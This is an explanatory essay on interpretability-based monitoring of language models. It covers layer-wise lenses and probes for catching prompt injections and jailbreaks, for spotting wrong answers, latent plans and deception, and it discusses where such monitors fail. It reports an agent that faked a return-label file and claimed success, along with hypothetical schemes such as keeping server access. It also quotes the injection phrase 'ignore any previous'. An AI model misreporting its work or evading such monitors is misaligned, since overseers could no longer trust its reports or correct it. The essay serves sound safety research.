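In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested the idea on prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text meant to override the model's instructions. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a message to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They used the tuned lens to record the probability of each possible answer after each layer. They then trained two standard outlier-detection algorithms on these trajectories, using only normal prompts.

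The table gives results for one of these algorithms, which flags a trajectory if it is unusually far from its nearest neighbours. As with the probes for hint use, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.00 is perfect.

| Task | Tuned lens trajectory | Logit lens trajectory | One middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Timing of everyday events (MC TACO) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
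| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

On the other four tasks, the tuned lens also scored 1.00, but so did the simple method in the last column, which doesn't use predictions. It measures how far the activations at one middle layer are from the normal average, giving more weight to directions in which activations normally vary little. The tuned lens clearly beat it on only one task out of nine. The attack evidently changed the activations a great deal, and the researchers could detect this without following a prediction through the layers. Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the two methods would work better than either.

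The attacks were also easy to spot because they all used the same sentence, with only the wrong answer changing. A search for "ignore any previous" would have caught every one.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested outlier detectors on a harder problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, then checked whether the detectors could distinguish the two behaviours on harder questions with new names.

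These detectors used activations and other internal measurements rather than prediction trajectories. One that also used the unlabelled test questions averaged 0.94 on Mistral but 0.79 on Llama, and no detector worked for every model and task. In a version of the test with only one name in each group, a detector had scored higher on most tasks, probably because it was detecting the name itself, which an outlier detector can't distinguish from an unusual way of reaching an answer.

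More recent work applies the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, applied the logit lens at eight layers of three open models and calculated the entropy of each readout:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is zero when the readout is certain of one token and high when it spreads its probability over many. The average entropy of a prompt revealed little about whether it was harmful. The trend from the start of the prompt to the end was more informative. They measured this trend by comparing every pair of tokens, taking the share of pairs in which entropy rises and subtracting the share in which it falls. With entropies of 6, 4, 5 and 3, one pair rises and five fall, which gives −0.67.

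Harmful and harmless prompts differed most clearly in the middle layers and less at the last one, so reading the intermediate layers did add information. But the trend was in how entropy changed along the text, not from layer to layer, and its direction depended on the model. Harmful prompts made entropy fall in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma. Harmless prompts were also harder to tell from harmful ones when written in a similar style. The researchers describe their result as a diagnosis of where the signal is, not a finished detector.

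A monitor can also follow a prompt through the layers without reading predictions. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. Jailbreaks tended to be closer to the malicious prompts in early layers and to move towards the harmless ones in later layers. The paper's detector looks for this movement.

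### Does slow convergence mean a wrong answer?

If layers refine a prediction, we might expect a model to settle more slowly, or less completely, when it is wrong. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, looked for this in GPT-2 XL. The model had to supply the last word of 330 English idioms. After each layer, they applied the logit lens and calculated

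−ln q(ŷ)

where ŷ is the word the model finally chose and q(ŷ) is the probability that the readout gave it. The value falls towards zero as the readout becomes certain of that word. It fell further for correct answers than for wrong ones.

The study's best-known result, a score of 0.92 for telling right answers from wrong ones, comes from the last layer alone. At that layer, the measure averaged 0.43 for right answers (corresponding to a probability of about 65 per cent) and 1.91 for wrong ones (about 15 per cent). So the detector only measures the model's confidence in its answer, which anyone who can see the output probabilities could also do. The study shows that the trajectories differ, but it doesn't show that following them improves detection.

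Some of the idioms were also nearly impossible to guess, because the prompt gave only their first word. Low confidence in such cases reflects the difficulty of the question as much as the model's ability. Brothers and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the two, and that it would miss the model's confident errors.

A larger study, *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), does find useful information in the intermediate layers. It applied the logit lens at every layer to the residual stream, to what the attention part adds, and to what the feed-forward part adds. It kept only the entropy of each readout, which gives 84 numbers for a model with 28 layers. A small classifier then learned to use these numbers to separate correct answers from false or unsupported ones. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, the classifier scored between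 0.81 and 0.94. When trained on one set of questions and tested on another, it still averaged 0.85.

Yang and colleagues also tested convergence by measuring how far each layer's readout was from the final one. This measure scored between 0.76 and 0.89, lower than the entropies on every set. It did worst on a set where the middle layers had already converged on the final prediction whether the answer was right or wrong. On the other three sets, the entropy of the residual stream alone did about as well as convergence, though with a simpler classifier. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from reading the attention and feed-forward parts separately, which a monitor that follows a single running prediction wouldn't do.

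The researchers ran each model over finished answers instead of monitoring it as it wrote them. A model may process a false answer it is given differently from one it is about to produce, so the scores may not carry over to live monitoring. *MICE for CATs* (2025) is closer to live monitoring because it decodes intermediate layers to estimate how much to trust an agent's calls to other programs.

On difficult reasoning problems, slow convergence can be a sign of higher accuracy. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, call a token "deep-thinking" if its logit lens readout comes close to the final prediction only in the last 15 per cent of layers. They had eight versions of reasoning models write 25 solutions to each problem in four collections of hard maths and science questions. For each model and collection, they sorted the solutions into five groups by their share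 of deep-thinking tokens. The correlation between this share and accuracy averaged 0.69 and was negative in only 2 of the 32 combinations of model and collection.

The relationship is much weaker for a single solution than 0.69 suggests, because averaging solutions into five groups hides most of the variation between them. Connecting words such as "and" tend to settle early, while numbers after an equals sign settle late, so a high share of late-settling tokens may partly mean that a solution contains more calculation and less filler. The share was still useful for selecting solutions. Chen and colleagues generated 48 solutions per problem, kept the half with the highest share in their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. This matched or beat the accuracy of a vote among all 48, with about half the computation.

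Earlier work with the tuned lens had found that models settle on wrong answers slightly later than right ones. Both results make sense if late settling mostly reflects how much processing a token needs. Predictions also normally converge late on some tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that when a model has to continue a complicated pattern, the readout can stay spread over many tokens until the last few layers. A monitor that treated every late answer as suspicious would therefore flag many good answers.

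### When later layers reverse the answer

A reversal, in which the middle layers favour the right answer but the output is wrong, looks more suspicious than a delay because the model can appear to be hiding the right answer.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, deliberately produced such reversals in 11 models. They gave each model up to 40 labelled examples and a new item to label, on 14 tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or negative. In some prompts they switched all the labels, so that positive texts were marked "negative" and negative texts "positive". They used the logit lens to measure accuracy after every layer.

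With correct examples, accuracy tended to rise with depth. With switched labels, it rose similarly at first, then began to fall at what the researchers call a critical layer. In GPT-J, accuracy in the two cases diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every task. Removing everything after layer 16 raised the model's accuracy with switched labels from 37 to 48 per cent. The effect was much smaller in some models. In GPT-NeoX, a similar cut raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

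The researchers traced part of GPT-J's fall in accuracy to attention heads in the later layers that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads, about 1 per cent of the total, closed 39 per cent of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and switched labels. Removing five random heads had little effect. The trajectory showed where the answer changed, but the researchers had to intervene on individual heads to find out why.

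Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model knows the right answer and imitates the wrong one. If 40 items in a text are labelled the wrong way round, the next one probably will be too, so the wrong label may well be the better prediction, and giving it doesn't have to involve concealment. And the early layers may give the right label only because they haven't yet taken the examples into account. In one task, the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", and the early readouts no longer did better than chance, so the early answers apparently depended on a link between the text and the ordinary meaning of the labels.

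Later layers have several other innocent reasons to change a prediction:

- **Formatting.** The model may have the answer but need to write a line break or an opening phrase first, as Phi-4-Reasoning did in the family stories.
- **Calibration**, which means matching confidence to accuracy. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that calibration in English improved steadily up to the last layer. In many other languages it was best around three-quarters of the way up and then got worse.
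- **Ordinary mistakes.** *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to find where models suppress the correct answer when they count characters, a task that gives them no reason to deceive anyone.

Difficult inputs cause reversals too. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models that can process images whether a picture contained a particular object. The tuned lens readout switched between "yes" and "no" more often when the picture was blurred or noisy, and when the object was less noticeable.

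A model can also deceive without its prediction reversing between layers. If it had settled on a false story earlier in the conversation, its prediction could move steadily toward each word of that story, because that word would be the natural continuation. Reversals are worth investigating, but a monitor would need other evidence to tell a concealed answer from a corrected guess.

### How much a trajectory contains

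Fedzechkina and colleagues also measured how much information is lost when a monitor keeps only the predictions. They trained probes to recover details of the picture from the full residual stream, from the tuned lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and from the model's final scores. Most of these details made no difference to the right answer. The results for Llama 3.2 11B, given as accuracy, are typical:

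| Detail (accuracy by guessing) | Full residual stream, best layer | "Yes" and "no" at every layer | Final "yes" and "no" only | About 80 final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in question (0.12) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Its shape (0.33) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Its material (0.50) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Whether a photo contains a person, when the question is about something else (0.50) | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

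The trajectory contains much less information than the residual stream but far more than the final "yes" and "no". A more flexible probe raised the trajectory's accuracy on the last row from 0.69 to 0.90. So a trajectory can contain information about things the model won't mention. But someone has to train a probe on labelled pictures to extract it, because a human reader can't infer "person" from a rising score for "yes".

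The last column shows the results of using the final scores of about 80 tokens. These did about as well as the trajectory of two tokens through 40 layers, which contains the same number of values. For visible properties of pictures, then, looking at more tokens in the final prediction was as good as looking at more layers. An intermediate result in a chain of reasoning might affect the final scores less, though, and the experiment didn't test that.

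### What distinct steps would offer instead

If the layers compute distinct steps, a monitor has to read each result at the token where it appears, so following only the last token through the layers isn't enough. In the question about the state containing Dallas, Gemma 3 4B used the "Texas" at the city's token and apparently didn't use the one at the end of the prompt.

Finding the best place to read even a simple property, such as a forecasting model's confidence, takes work. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes training probes on all 36 layers, at several points in the model's written reasoning, and with three ways of combining activations. Layers 19 to 24 worked best. The researchers could run this search because they knew which forecasts had come true, but developers have no similar record of when a model has a hidden plan.

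Checking more places also produces more false alarms. A prompt of 2,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers has 120,000 combinations of layer and position, compared with 60 if the monitor follows only the last token. If a readout wrongly shows a worrying word at one in 10,000 combinations, a harmless prompt of this length will produce about 12 false alarms on average.

A monitor that reads intermediate results could reveal the reason for an answer. Suppose a model that screens loan applications is about to write "reject". Whatever the cause, the trajectory of predictions might show "reject" overtaking "approve" at layer 35. An intermediate result might be "bankrupt", which the model took from the applicant's accounts, or "foreign", which it inferred from the applicant's name. The bank would want to respond very differently in the two cases. It could also test the explanation by replacing "foreign"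 with "local" in the activations and checking whether the decision changed.

The evidence that early layers build results and late layers adjust predictions suggests using both methods. Following the prediction through the later layers takes little compute, so a developer could use it as an alarm and search the earlier layers for intermediate results only when it goes off. But if the model inferred "foreign" early on and its prediction then moved steadily towards "reject", the prediction's path would look normal and the developer would not search the earlier layers.

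## Detecting a plan before it is carried out

A monitor that reads a decision while the model is making it has almost no time to act, because the model outputs the decision at the end of the same forward pass. But if a model represents what it is going to write in advance, a monitor could detect that plan several tokens, or perhaps several actions, before the model carries it out.

To detect a plan before it is carried out, a monitor must distinguish the plan from everything else in the activations that relates to later text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose a narrow definition of planning with two conditions. First, the model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept later, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write earlier text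 that prepares for that word or concept, which they call backward planning.

The backward condition rules out many cases that might look like planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict the number three places ahead, but the model only has to add two each time. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so "Austin" hasn't affected the word in between.

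A goal pursued over many actions differs from a plan for specific actions. An agent that aims to keep its access to a server could take hundreds of actions toward that goal without representing any of them far in advance. Nearly all experiments so far have studied planned words, which are much easier to test than such goals.

### Information about later tokens

A single activation often contains information about more than the next token. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took the residual stream at one token of a text, such as the "in" of "Madison Square Garden is located in", and inserted it into an unrelated prompt that they had trained to bring out later tokens. When they also supplied the next token, "New", the model could often continue with "York". With activations from the middle layers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the token after next matched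 the original more than 48 per cent of the time. A baseline that guessed from the preceding token alone matched it 20 per cent of the time.

A model's activations can contain information about later tokens without the model having a plan. For example, a model that has worked out "New York" in order to write "New" already has information about "York" in its activations. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which makes later tokens easier to predict.

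Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, name the two possible explanations. The pre-caching hypothesis is that a model computes things at the current token that are useless there but will help later. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is that it computes only what helps with the current prediction, and some of this happens to be useful again. Training could produce pre-caching, because an error at a late token changes how the model processes the earlier tokens it attended to. The researchers therefore removed this part of the training signal to produce "myopic" models, whose computation at each position was trained only to improve the prediction made there.

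The first experiment used an artificial task in which a small transformer sometimes had to add up the values of sin(10x) for the last ten numbers x. The easy way is to compute each sine when its number arrives, even though the sine isn't useful yet. Ordinary models learned to do this. In one version of the task, their error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. So transformers can learn to prepare for later tokens when the task requires it.

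Ordinary text seems to demand it much less. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of the smallest GPT-2 and compared their average loss:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 | 30 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. But in a second experiment, on Pythia models, the gap grew with model size, and Wu and colleagues considered it no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. The measure is also an average over ordinary text, which can hide planning in rare cases. Rhyming couplets make up very little of that text, so a model could plan every rhyme it writes and barely affect the average.

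Later evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps on Gemma 2's activations to predict tokens up to five places ahead. Features that arose through pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that directly help with the next token, which again supports breadcrumbs. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that results differed by task. In models trained on strings from an artificial grammar, the computation before the first output token was related mainly to the next few tokens, while in models trained to find paths it contained a good deal of information about much later tokens. Neither result shows that the model used a future token to choose an earlier one.

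### Why the word before the rhyme matters

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. In an example from Anthropic, the first line is about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The 2025 study of that model found features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases.

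Gurnee and colleagues found the same thing with the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight", and Claude then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, Claude's line ended with "morning light" instead.

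The model must have been using the last word of the line to choose the one before it, because the exchange also changed "coming" to "morning". If the model had only stored a rhyme for later and chosen the rest of the line without it, the exchange would have produced "the coming light".

However, "morning" and "light" often occur together, so a representation of "light" might raise the score of "morning" directly, as any mention of dawn would. In that case, the model would be influenced by a topic rather than preparing for a particular ending.

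Hanna and Ameisen tested this kind of explanation on a simpler task, using five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an", and "an" is right only because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. Setting the features they found for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely. In cases the models had got wrong, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely.

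With every other feature held fixed, the boost did harm as often as it helped. It should still have worked if "accountant" promoted "an" directly, so the planned word seems to work largely through other features, which select the article. The researchers got similar results for "is" and "are", where the model has to know how many dogs are left before it can choose the verb. Planning one word ahead is modest, but it meets both conditions.

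### How far ahead do open models plan?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on couplets and simple questions. They calculated the average difference between activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations at a single token. This usually changed the rhyme, and could also change the words before it. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

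Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model had no reason to rhyme, so if it still chose a word with the right sound more often than chance, the remaining words must have been leading towards it. Every model did this, for both normal and steered lines. Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning a universal mechanism, though a weaker one in small models.

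Hanna and Ameisen came to a more negative conclusion about planning in couplets. They could steer the larger Qwen models to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60 per cent. But a steered model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from a line written under steering than from the original line, so the steered line didn't seem to prepare for the new ending. Most of the time, the model began its second line with little planning. Features that mark the approaching end of a line then made it attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound it needed.

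Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model, which already pushed it strongly towards one rhyme or another, so the wording of the second line could add little. Maar and colleagues removed everything except that wording, so even slight preparation would show up. That preparation may also have been confined to the last few words, since "bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light". Hanna and Ameisen found features in the largest Qwen model that set up short phrases such as "in the night", and in Gemma 2 9B the two attention heads that matter most for the rhyme usually act near the end of the line. Both sets of results suggest to me that these models prepare for a rhyme over a few words, and rarely over a whole line.

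### Where a monitor would have to look

A monitor also needs to look for the plan in the right place. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on rhyming couplets to predict from the line break which rhyme word the model would write about eight tokens later. The probes worked well on the largest Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. Probes that looked eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing common words, so the models were handling the couplets differently.

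The researchers then replaced activations with those from a line with a different rhyme, at every layer but only one token. The table shows how often the model switched to the new rhyme:

| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used what the probe could read at the line break. In that model, control over the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62, and five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer. The other models kept going back to the word they had to rhyme with. (Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma 2 9B at the line break, so Gemma 3 27B isn't unique.)

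The high figures for the last word are not evidence of a plan. Replacing that word's activations in the early layers is much like changing "fright" to "fear" in the prompt, which would naturally lead the model to produce a different rhyme. Ma and Rui also did not measure whether the words before the rhyme changed, so even their result for Gemma 3 27B, which comes from just five pairs of prompts, establishes only forward planning.

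In Qwen or Llama, a probe on the activations at the line break could detect which rhyme was coming. But editing those activations would not prevent the rhyme, because the model would get it from another position in the text.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

A final answer can also be planned. If a model settles on an answer before writing the reasoning that leads to it, that reasoning didn't produce the answer. Maar and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations that justified those answers.

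Zahedi and colleagues looked for early answers in Gemma 3 4B. They asked it 400 questions, told it to think step by step, and kept the 258 it got right. They then checked whether either lens ranked the final answer first at any layer of any token before the written reasoning began. With so many layers and tokens checked, a lens could rank the answer first by chance, so they ran the same check on a plausible wrong answer.

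| Type of question | Right answer, Jacobian lens | Right answer, logit lens | Wrong answer, either lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 92% | 89% | at most 5% |
| Combining two facts | 43% | 39% | at most 5% |
| Deduction and tracking changes | 63% | 53% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 5% | 7% | 16–20% |

When the model was asked for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House, the Jacobian lens's top word at the question mark was "Canberra" from layer 25 of 34, before the model had written "Australia". On the ordering puzzles, however, the right answer showed up no more often than a wrong one, and the model seems to have worked out the answer while writing.

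If the model had the answer from the start, its chain of thought may be an explanation added afterwards, and it could leave out whatever led the model to that answer. A chain of thought is more trustworthy on problems like the ordering puzzles, where the model apparently can't find the answer without it. Korbak and colleagues set the same condition for relying on written reasoning.

But an early answer isn't necessarily a plan. Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, so they don't know whether the model used the early answer. It might have computed "Canberra" twice, once while reading the question and again from its written steps. They suggest replacing the early answer with a different one and seeing what changes. If the written steps changed to support the new answer, the early answer would be a plan in the narrow sense. If only the final answer changed, it would not depend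 on the written steps. If nothing changed, the early answer would be readable but unused, like the "Texas" at the end of the Dallas question.

### What each view predicts

If layers refine an estimate of the next token, a monitor would probably detect little of a plan in advance. After "Prepared to face the", the readouts would converge on "coming", and "fight" would appear only when it was the next word to predict. A monitor that follows the prediction through the layers would detect nothing unusual, because "coming" is an ordinary next word.

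The distinct-computation view predicts that "fight" appears as an intermediate result before the model chooses "coming", and that replacing it changes both words. The couplets from Claude and the choice between "a" and "an" in Qwen fit this prediction. The refinement view could also explain why later words are decodable if the layers refine an estimate of the whole continuation rather than just the next word. But once the estimate of one word depends on the estimate of another, the two views are hard to tell apart.

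The Jacobian lens is a better choice than the tuned lens for a monitor trying to detect plans, because it also accounts for effects on later tokens. However, a word it shows may be only a topic or an association.

### From a planned word to a scheme

A plan for how to end a couplet is about as easy to detect as any plan, because the ending is usually one word, a few tokens away, in a known position, and the first line narrows down what it can be. By contrast, a plan to copy a company's data might take a hundred commands, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones, and may contain no single word that reveals it.

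Hanna and Ameisen recognise that a hidden goal can affect a model's behaviour without producing one revealing token. For these cases, they suggest starting from a more general action, such as a refusal or a particular recommendation, and tracing its causes backwards. They know of little work that has done this.

A model could also keep only the goal in its activations, rather than a whole scheme, and work out the next action from the conversation so far. This is more likely because one forward pass allows only a limited number of dependent steps, too few for a long scheme. A monitor might then find only the next action, such as listing the files in a folder, which looks harmless by itself. It would have to find the goal to recognise the scheme.

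Detecting planned rhymes gives little reason to expect that a monitor could detect a model's goals. Hanna and Ameisen found that models use different mechanisms to choose an article, such as "a" or "an", and to complete a couplet. Maar and colleagues found that rhymes and answers to questions depend on different attention heads. Models seem to learn planning one kind of task at a time, so a detector that works on one kind may miss plans in another.

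The results of these studies may also be too reassuring because the models were small. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen 3, but planning increased with model size, and the largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters. They suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", it still continues from "an", so the mistake doesn't affect its later predictions. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning.

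Long schemes give a monitor more chances to detect the model's goal, because the model has to act on it repeatedly. If a monitor had a 5 per cent chance of detecting the goal at each step, and the chances were independent, it would detect it at least once in 50 steps about 92 per cent of the time. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 per step, it would also flag about 5 per cent of harmless 50-step tasks. But the chances probably aren't independent, because a lens that has no word for the goal could miss it at all 50 steps.

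## Detecting deception before it reaches the output

A long scheme may never show in any single word, but a deceptive statement appears at a definite place in the text, so a monitor can be aimed at roughly the right spot. A model deceives when it represents one thing internally and conveys another in order to mislead. A model that repeats a common error is therefore wrong but not deceptive. A model can also deceive without writing anything false, for example by reporting the half of a job it finished and leaving out the half it abandoned.

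*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which AI agents had to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and email the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file with the original file's name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task.

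The second agent had seen that the label was unreadable, so its report contradicted information it had. It's harder to tell whether the agent aimed to mislead. Its activations might have represented something like "the user mustn't find out", or it might simply have followed the usual pattern of successful reports. Zhang and colleagues judge only behaviour, not intent. They distinguish falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment (leaving out a known fact that the report should have included) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem).

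### Labelling a lie

To train or test a detector, researchers need examples they know are deceptive. They can't look up what a model believes, so they infer it from how the model answers in other circumstances. Kretschmar and colleagues did this for several open models in Liars' Bench, a collection of examples they published in 2025. In the setting that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses to train probes, a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

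Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families by asking a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure and looking for contradictions. They then had GPT-5 review the candidates with all the background information, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

A model's output can contradict its internal representations for reasons other than deception. One prompt tells the model to act as a drug company's press officer, and the model then blames a recall on packaging instead of contamination. The model may represent "this character would deny it" rather than "I am lying", or the role may change what it treats as true. A model that switches to the user's wrong answer may only be following a habit of agreeing, without planning to mislead.

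In another test, the researchers showed the model examples in which a star marked the right option, then put the star next to a wrong one. The model chose the starred option and justified it from the content of the question, never mentioning the star. This explanation was misleading but not necessarily deceptive, because the computation that produced it may have had no information about why the model picked that option.

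Another approach is to train a model to lie. *Did you lie?*, an AISI study by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found that many models trained this way don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they state. If training has made a model believe its false statement, a detector is right not to flag it, but the test counts this as a failure. The researchers therefore trained 13 reasoning models whose written reasoning shows that they believe something other than what they state.

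### What a probe can learn instead

A typical deception probe calculates

P(deceptive) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is an activation, w is a direction that the probe has learned, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A simple choice for w is the average activation over deceptive examples minus the average over honest ones. Everything that differs between the two sets then ends up in w. If the deceptive examples all begin with an instruction to lie, the probe may detect the instruction, and if they are mostly about weapons, it may detect the topic.

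*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6 per cent of the variance in their performance to the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). A baseline probe scored 0.374, below chance, at detecting lies about facts the model knew. The paper notes that developers want to detect worrying deception without flagging harmless role-play.

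Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, got a much better result in 2025. One of its methods added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" after the model's reply, then applied a probe to the activations there. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that this separated deceptive replies from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

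Moustafa and colleagues then trained a probe of the same design on 1,000 examples from a different dataset and tested it on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. Its average score on Mistral Small 3.1 was 0.41, worse than guessing. An ordinary linear probe, which reads the reply itself, did only slightly better overall, and its results varied enormously:

| Kind of lie | Probe 20% of the way up | Probe 66% of the way up | New probe trained on this kind of lie |
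|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be something it isn't, such as a human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender, a secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

A score of 0.13 means the probe ranked an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie 87 per cent of the time. Liars' Bench reported a similar figure, 0.12, for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a false denial in the opposite way to a plain fabrication, although they acknowledge that the large difference between their training and test data probably contributes. Reversing the probe would fix the last row but turn the 0.84 in the first row into 0.16, so an operator would need to know what kind of lie to expect before interpreting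 the score.

The last column comes from probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, using the activations after Apollo's follow-up question. It shows that the model's activations did contain information that separated the lies from the honest replies, though that information may not have been about deception. In the last row, for example, every lie is a denial, so a probe could score well just by recognising denials.

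More flexible detectors have the same problem. Moustafa and colleagues found no consistent gain from more complex probes or from sparse autoencoder features. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned whole Gemma 3 models to judge whether a reply was a lie, and the score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Detectors transferred better between kinds of deception that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied having one ability also recognised deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play.

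*Did you lie?* reports that when researchers told models to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. When models had learned to lie in training, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. This difference matters for safety because a model that deceives its developers on its own initiative would probably be more like the models that learned to lie in training than those told to lie.

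### Agents that misreport their work

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues gave nine models 477 tasks that involved some pressure, such as a corrupted file, an order from someone in authority or a threat to the agent's future use. They did not instruct the agents to lie. An AI judge compared each agent's report with what the agent had seen and done. Among the cases it could decide, the judge found deception in a quarter of those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none for Claude Opus 5.

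The researchers then tested a probe for falsification on 332 transcripts from Gemini models, 37 of which contained a false claim. It scored 0.979. That sounds close to perfect, but the score averages over every possible threshold, while a monitor has to pick one:

| False alarms per harmless turn | False reports caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 |

The left column counts turns, and a job in this benchmark takes about 16 turns. If the probe had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each turn, and false alarms were independent across turns, it would flag about 15 per cent of honest jobs.

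Gemini's activations are not public, so the researchers replayed its transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. The probe therefore can't have detected anything that Gemini represented internally but didn't write. It may have worked because GLM's activations reflected a mismatch between a tool's output and the agent's report. This is useful, but it is closer to a lightweight text monitor than to reading the deceiving model's internal states.

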